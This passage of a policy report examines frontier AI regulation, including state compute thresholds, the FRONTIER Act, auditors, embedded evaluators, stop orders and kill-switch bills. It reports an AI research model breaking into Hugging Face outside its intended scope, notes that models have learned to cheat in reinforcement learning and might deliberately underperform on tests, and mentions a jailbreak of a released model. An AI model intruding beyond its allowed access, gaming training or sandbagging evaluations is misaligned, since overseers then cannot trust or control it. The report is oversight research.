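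Most of the specific duties, however, do not apply to the smaller models. The company does not have to publish a release report, and the required risk assessments cover only frontier models. An accident with a smaller model can't count as a critical safety incident either, because each of the four descriptions in the definition requires a frontier model. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations carried out a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage, its developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report it. The same would be true under New York's definition.

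An update can push a model over the compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If a later update uses another 2 × 10^25, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version is a frontier model, even if it is hardly more capable than the previous version.

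A company might also be able to avoid the threshold by training a very large model, keeping it internal and having it generate training data for a smaller model that it releases. SB 53 does not clearly count the large model's computing towards the smaller one's total. The law would still cover internal use of the large model, but the company might be able to release the smaller one without having to report on it. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, generally count computing that a developer uses to generate training data.

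The EU threshold of 10^25 operations works better for now. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations is at almost ten times the threshold, and one that used a fifth as much would still be covered. But the margin will shrink as developers need less computing to reach the same ability. If they needed only a third as much each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. After that, the Commission would have to rely on designating models one by one.

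The 30-day review avoids this problem because its benchmark measures what a model can do, but a developer can't be sure in advance whether a model is covered. A law could combine the two approaches by covering any model that exceeds a computing threshold or reaches a published level of ability. SB 53 leaves such changes to the legislature, although the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

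Outsiders can't easily check any of these totals. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had typically been too high, so SB 53 may never have covered some models that people assumed it did.

### Should federal law override the states?

In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists California's among the targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress has yet to pass any of several bills on the subject.

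The best argument for federal override of state law is that frontier models are a national matter. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for everyone. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge about hacking and weapons that California's emergency office lacks. A developer facing a serious incident would probably rather make one report to an agency that can help than file several with offices that lack the expertise. Wiley says the RAISE Act's separate standard is in tension with the administration's wish for a single federal law instead of a "fragmented patchwork".

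So far the patchwork of state laws is not very burdensome for frontier developers. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and a company that reports within 72 hours will normally meet both deadlines. Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, and California's SB 53 contains a similar provision. The federal government could therefore adopt a reporting duty that both states recognise, which would remove much of the duplication without overriding either state's law. The burden could still grow if New York's regulators write many rules of their own or if more states pass different laws.

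The case against overriding state laws depends mostly on what would replace them. Executive Order 14409 requires no incident reports and no assessment of internal use, and its framework is secret. If Congress cancelled the state laws and relied on that framework, American developers would lose their main legal duties to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's rules would still apply to models they sell in Europe, but mostly not to those they use only internally.

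The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) makes this argument more bluntly. It accuses Trump of leaving regulation to the companies, and proposes going further with mandatory independent checks and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Newsom is a political opponent of the president, but he is right that no federal law currently imposes comparable duties.

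Even a federal copy of SB 53 could make things worse if it prevented states from improving on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes making SB 53 the national standard for this reason among others, and quotes Newsom's admission that the law "does a little, not enough". Within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, the most serious known break-in fell outside its definition of an incident, and its computing threshold may already exclude most of one leading developer's models. A federal law that fixed both problems and gave inspectors real access would be a much better trade for the powers states would lose.

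## What would continuous oversight consist of, and what would it cost?

Continuous oversight means that outsiders keep checking a developer while it trains a model, uses it internally, releases it and changes it. The EU's rules contain parts of such a system. The most detailed American plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

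The idea is older than the current bills. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested creating a supervisory authority to enforce safety rules, and possibly requiring licences to release or even develop frontier models. Later proposals mostly rely less on a single decision before release and more on checking the company over time.

### Regulating the company or the model

A law about frontier models must define which models it covers, and such definitions can go out of date quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that thresholds designed before "reasoning" models existed would have missed them, because these models got much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the original training. If future models keep learning while people use them, there may never be a finished version to regulate. The paper therefore argues for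 regulating the developer instead, an approach called entity-based regulation.

A continuous oversight law would give companies above a certain size duties for every model they train, whatever they call it and whether or not they sell it. It could cover both OpenAI's supposedly minor update to GPT-4o and its internal research model in the Hugging Face incident. But company size is an imperfect guide to danger, because a small company could cheaply build a dangerous model from an open-weight one, and large companies also make many harmless products.

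The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties as they grow:

- **Any such company** must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, and must report serious incidents.
- **A large developer** must also follow a published safety framework, hire an auditor every year and send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
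- **A very large developer** must also pass through continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation. The thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

A company enters a higher tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and spending figures. A research company that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would have only the basic duties, even though it might have one of the most capable models in the world.

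The computing threshold is a bigger problem. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations in training, so they would not count as frontier models under the FRONTIER Act. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, even though developers need less and less computing to reach the same ability.

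### Auditors and the companies that pay them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats auditing as a continuing examination of the whole company, not only its models. It distinguishes levels of assurance by how much confidence an audit can justify, and calls for deep and secure access to information.

The FRONTIER Act would create two checks of this kind. The yearly auditor examines whether a company follows its own safety framework. The licensed independent verification organisation judges whether the framework and the company's protections are good enough. Suppose a company promises to monitor a tenth of its AI agents' work and does so. It would pass the audit, but the verifier could still conclude that a tenth was too little.

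The verifier would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to assess the response. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have to report it within seven days. The company would publish each regular report, with redactions, within 30 days. The company could be fined for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill does not clearly require it to carry out the recommendations.

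Under both checks, the company chooses who examines it and would normally pay them. This arrangement failed at the energy company Enron, whose accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, earned large fees while approving its misleading accounts. The FRONTIER Act bans making the yearly auditor's pay depend on the result, and would let the Commerce Department revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the Act also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which may persuade more organisations to do the work but gives them less reason to be careful.

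A stronger safeguard would be to collect a fee from all large developers and let the government assign the verifiers. A verifier could then criticise a company without fear of losing its next contract. The government would gain more influence over who inspects which company, so the assignments would need fixed rules.

Even independent auditors need standards to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law did not spell out the prerequisites for audits, severe-risk evaluations and comparable reports.

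The FRONTIER Act provides for standards, but they would take time. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write the rules for verifiers. If the department licensed the first verifier at the end of November, the largest developers would have until the end of November 2028 to hire one. In those 21 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would double more than four times at the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026.

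### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works at the company every day can see more than an auditor who visits once a year. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow improvements in their models so that safety work could keep up. One step in his plan was for companies to embed evaluators with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and asks for a law requiring them.

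Embedded evaluators are most useful for checking internal deployment. Before a company gives an unreleased model broad permissions, evaluators could ask which systems the model can reach, whether monitoring is running and who can switch it off. An evaluator at OpenAI could usefully have asked about monitoring before the Hugging Face intrusion. METR's examination of OpenAI's agent monitoring in October 2026 showed that outsiders with deep access can find weaknesses in a company's internal controls.

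Evaluators could also leak secrets or become too friendly with the people they are checking. The risk of leaks is manageable, since thousands of employees already have access and a few evaluators would add little to it. The FRONTIER Act would let companies limit annual auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on site. To keep evaluators independent, AI regulators could limit how long they stay at one company, as US bank regulators do with lead examiners at large banks.

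Users' privacy needs more protection than the FRONTIER Act offers. An evaluator may want to read customers' conversations to find out how people misuse a model. The bill gives verifiers unredacted records and lets companies impose security rules only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The government can request the verifiers' supporting material, so officials might be able to read private conversations unless another privacy law prevented it. A better rule would give evaluators statistics and small samples with names removed, and keep identifiable conversations inside the company. Records of a company's own AI agents raise this problem much less often.

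A company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning. This objection applies less to evaluators required by law, provided the company cannot dismiss them for unwelcome findings.

### Retesting after a defined change

The FRONTIER Act would require a company to publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change to a model's deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, offering a new kind of fine-tuning and releasing the model's parameters. The Commerce Department would write detailed criteria. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably not have counted, because the bill covers only catastrophic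 risk.

A more precise rule could depend on measured results. The developer would run a standard set of automatic tests after every change, and a large enough difference would trigger a full retest by outsiders. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 20% of runs at launch, and any result above 30% triggers a retest. The developer updates the model once a month without making it any better at hacking. Chance alone would still trigger some retests:

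| Runs after each update | Chance of a false alarm per update | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 7% |

More runs are worth the money. At the $168 median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on UK AISI's Zero Energy network, 100 runs after each of 12 updates a year would cost about $200,000. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, though it excludes the cost of building a good test, which is much harder than running one. Developers could release urgent repairs immediately and test them afterwards.

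### Investigating incidents

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe it had happened. Unlike California's law, it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as such an incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face would probably have been reportable if the research model had used enough computing to count as a frontier model. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that a model that attacked the wrong target because of a configuration error was still under control.

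Continuous oversight also requires someone to investigate why incidents happen. The bill would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment after an incident, but it creates no specialist investigator. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and is separate from the agency that certifies aircraft, so it can criticise that agency's decisions. A similar body for AI could have examined the faulty test environments that Irregular supplied to several developers, instead of leaving each company to investigate its own incident.

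Companies may tell investigators less if they expect their answers to appear in lawsuits. US law deals with this in aviation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, although victims can still sue using other evidence. Congress could adopt the same rule for AI.

Congress may also investigate for itself. Before the November elections, IAPP reported that House Democrats were preparing for a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber. They have since won it, and such a committee could obtain documents that companies withhold from METR or the public, but it would have less technical expertise than a permanent investigator.

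### A power to stop a model

The hardest question is who may stop a model and how quickly a court can overrule them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and the bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The company could challenge a final order in federal court, but a court could not normally review an order while it was still provisional. The whole 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 could have taken place under a provisional order without a judge examining the reasons.

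The bill would still have put more limits on the government than it faced in June. An order would have to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and suggest a fix if one would be enough. It could apply to just one group of users or require a particular safeguard. The bill would also be the only legal way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could not use export controls for that purpose, though they might try to justify them on other grounds.

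Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model available.

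Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken order could cost a company 45 days of sales before a court examines it. Anthropic's draft, however, would leave the public exposed to a real danger until a judge acts. One compromise would be an order that takes effect immediately but expires after a week unless a judge extends it.

Broader powers, such as requiring government approval before a company releases a model, would raise constitutional questions. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to accept a well-designed approval system, partly because free speech protections probably do not cover a model's parameters. But they think Congress would have to grant the power, and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence.

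A stop order on an open-weight model would have to come before release to have much effect, because afterwards it could only prevent the developer from hosting more copies.

### How other industries do it

Mark and Scher use aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as models for approving AI. Banking is also a useful comparison because examiners keep checking a bank long after it opens.

| | Checked once | Checked continually | Who pays | Where the comparison fails |
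|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Trials before approval | Side effects and factories | Companies pay for trials; their fees and taxpayers fund the regulator | An approved drug keeps its formula, but a developer may change a model every month |
| Aviation | The aircraft's design and the factory's production system | Maintenance, accidents and required repairs | Manufacturers pay for tests; taxes largely fund the regulator | Engineers can predict when a wing will break much better than how a model will behave |
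| Banking | The application to open a bank | Capital, lending and internal controls | Mostly banks, through fees | Examiners can count a bank's capital, but AI has no agreed equivalent |
| Nuclear power | The plant's design and site | Daily operation, with inspectors based at the plant | Mostly operators, through fees | A reactor stays in one place, but anyone with a model's parameters can copy it |

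In all four industries, continual checks supplement the initial approval rather than replace it. They also depend on regulators who understand what they see and act on it. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them in time. An embedded AI evaluator could fail in the same way if nobody has to listen to them.

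### Where the American bills stand

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the new bill as the text for one part of that draft. The main federal proposals differ most in who could stop a model:

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties for companies | Who could stop a model |
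|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced on 23 July | Safety framework, audits and incident reports; continuous assessment of the largest | Commerce Department, with court review afterwards |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Courts, through injunctions against companies that break the rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced on 23 July | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down models | Department of Homeland Security |
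| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; revisions promised | Assessments by registered evaluators | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

The Great American AI Act would apply its audits to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the act's transparency and audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. An expiry date would push Congress to update the rules, but they could also lapse because Congress was busy or divided.

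Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that defy a shutdown order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that companies able to shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers.

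A shutdown switch would have done little at OpenAI, because the company could stop its agents but did not know what they were doing. Tom's Hardware describes the government's power as applying to deployed models, so it might not cover a model used only inside a company. The Trump administration would decide when to use the switch, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. The shutdown of Fable 5 gives companies reason to want firm legal limits on that power.

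Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on independent evaluation. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted on X that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

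Both bills would override state laws such as California's SB 53, but the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department write and update federal standards in return. By Hashim's account, Anthropic's draft does not let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This is hard to reconcile with the policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, which recommended interpreting any override of state law narrowly.

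Hashim still prefers Anthropic's draft on a few points, including company security and the risks of automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company plans to revise the draft. Amodei's November essay went further than the draft by calling for laws on embedded evaluators and the speed of AI progress.

The two introduced bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. If they lapse, the sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

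### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Such a limit, unlike a review before release, could apply during a model's training.

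Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

*perplexity* = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can track perplexity throughout training, and it often improves steadily, which makes it convenient for setting limits in advance.

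Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure four days later and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected to using the measure to set limits. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

These are serious objections. A model can become much better at hacking through reinforcement learning, better software around it or more computing power per task, without getting better at predicting text. If companies shifted their efforts to reinforcement learning, they would also do more of the kind of training in which models have learned to cheat. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both before comparing their results.

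A limit based on several private tests of hacking, biology and AI research would be harder to game. It would have to be updated often as models became too capable for the tests, and models might deliberately underperform on them. Perplexity could still give early warning that a model needs closer examination.

Someone would also have to check that companies kept to an agreement among themselves. Karpf's objection to industry self-policing applies here too, and an agreement between competitors to hold back products could raise questions under competition law. A government could deal with both problems by setting the limits itself, but that would give it more power over which models companies may build.

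### Three cases

The cases below resemble the Fable 5 jailbreak, the Hugging Face intrusion and the GPT-4o update. "Record" means a measure would document the problem but probably not stop it.

| | Jailbreak found three days after launch | Accident during internal testing | Unannounced update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | Might prevent it, if testers found the jailbreak first | No effect | No effect |
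| Retesting after changes | Detects whether the repaired filter works | No effect, unless internal versions are covered | Detects measured faults, if the developer runs the tests |
| Incident reports and investigation | Record; may prevent a repeat | Record; may prevent a repeat elsewhere | Record, if the harm is serious enough |
| Yearly audit | Record of how the company responded | Might prevent it by finding missing controls | Record, perhaps months later |
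| Embedded evaluators | Detect it sooner, if they see the warnings | Might prevent or detect it | Detect it, if they see release plans |
| Checks on internal deployment | Little effect | Best chance of preventing it | Might detect faults while staff use the update |
| Regulation of the whole company | No effect by itself | Extends other checks to unreleased models | Extends other checks to minor updates |
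| Power to stop a model | Could prevent further misuse | Too late for the first break-in, but could stop others | Could withdraw it, but only in an extreme case |
| Capability limits | Might delay the launch until safeguards improve | Might prevent it, if they apply during training | Little effect, unless the update increases capability |

None of the measures would reliably prevent the jailbreak, because attackers keep searching after testers have finished. Quick detection and repair therefore matter more than a longer review. A power to stop the model would help if the jailbreak were universal, but Amazon's narrower technique probably would not have met the FRONTIER Act's test for a catastrophic risk.

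An important safeguard against a similar accident is to examine the test environment before the model uses it. An embedded evaluator could do this, but might focus on the model and trust an outside supplier's set-up, as the companies did. After an accident, an incident investigator could warn other companies that used the same supplier.

Unannounced updates are easiest to catch if developers must keep a complete log of changes and let evaluators read it. To find a problem with an update, evaluators would still need the right test, or access to staff who had doubts about it, as OpenAI's testers did about GPT-4o.

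### Money, experts and slower releases

Oversight would be cheap compared with building frontier models. Five full-time evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House Accord would cost $15 million a year, or $2.5 million per company, assuming $500,000 a year per evaluator, including equipment and security. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the evaluators would add less than 0.1% to that spending.

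Government would also need more money. The Great American AI Act would give CAISI $300 million over three years. That averages $100 million a year, about ten times CAISI's reported yearly budget of $10 million and slightly more than Britain spends on UK AISI.

Delays could cost companies more than the evaluators' salaries. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a company would not need approval to release a model. It could publish its report the same day, while the verifier was still working, and only an emergency order could stop the release. A licensing system would offer a better chance of preventing harm, but mistakes or staff shortages at the regulator could delay useful products.

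The shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. The example above needs only 30 evaluators, but they would have to understand frontier models, work independently of the companies and turn down the companies' much higher salaries. Some of the best candidates have worked at the companies they would inspect, and a strict conflict-of-interest rule could exclude them. In case there are too few verifiers, the FRONTIER Act would start the deadline for hiring one only after the government had licensed an organisation with room for another client. It would also require a yearly report to Congress on whether the market was large and independent enough.
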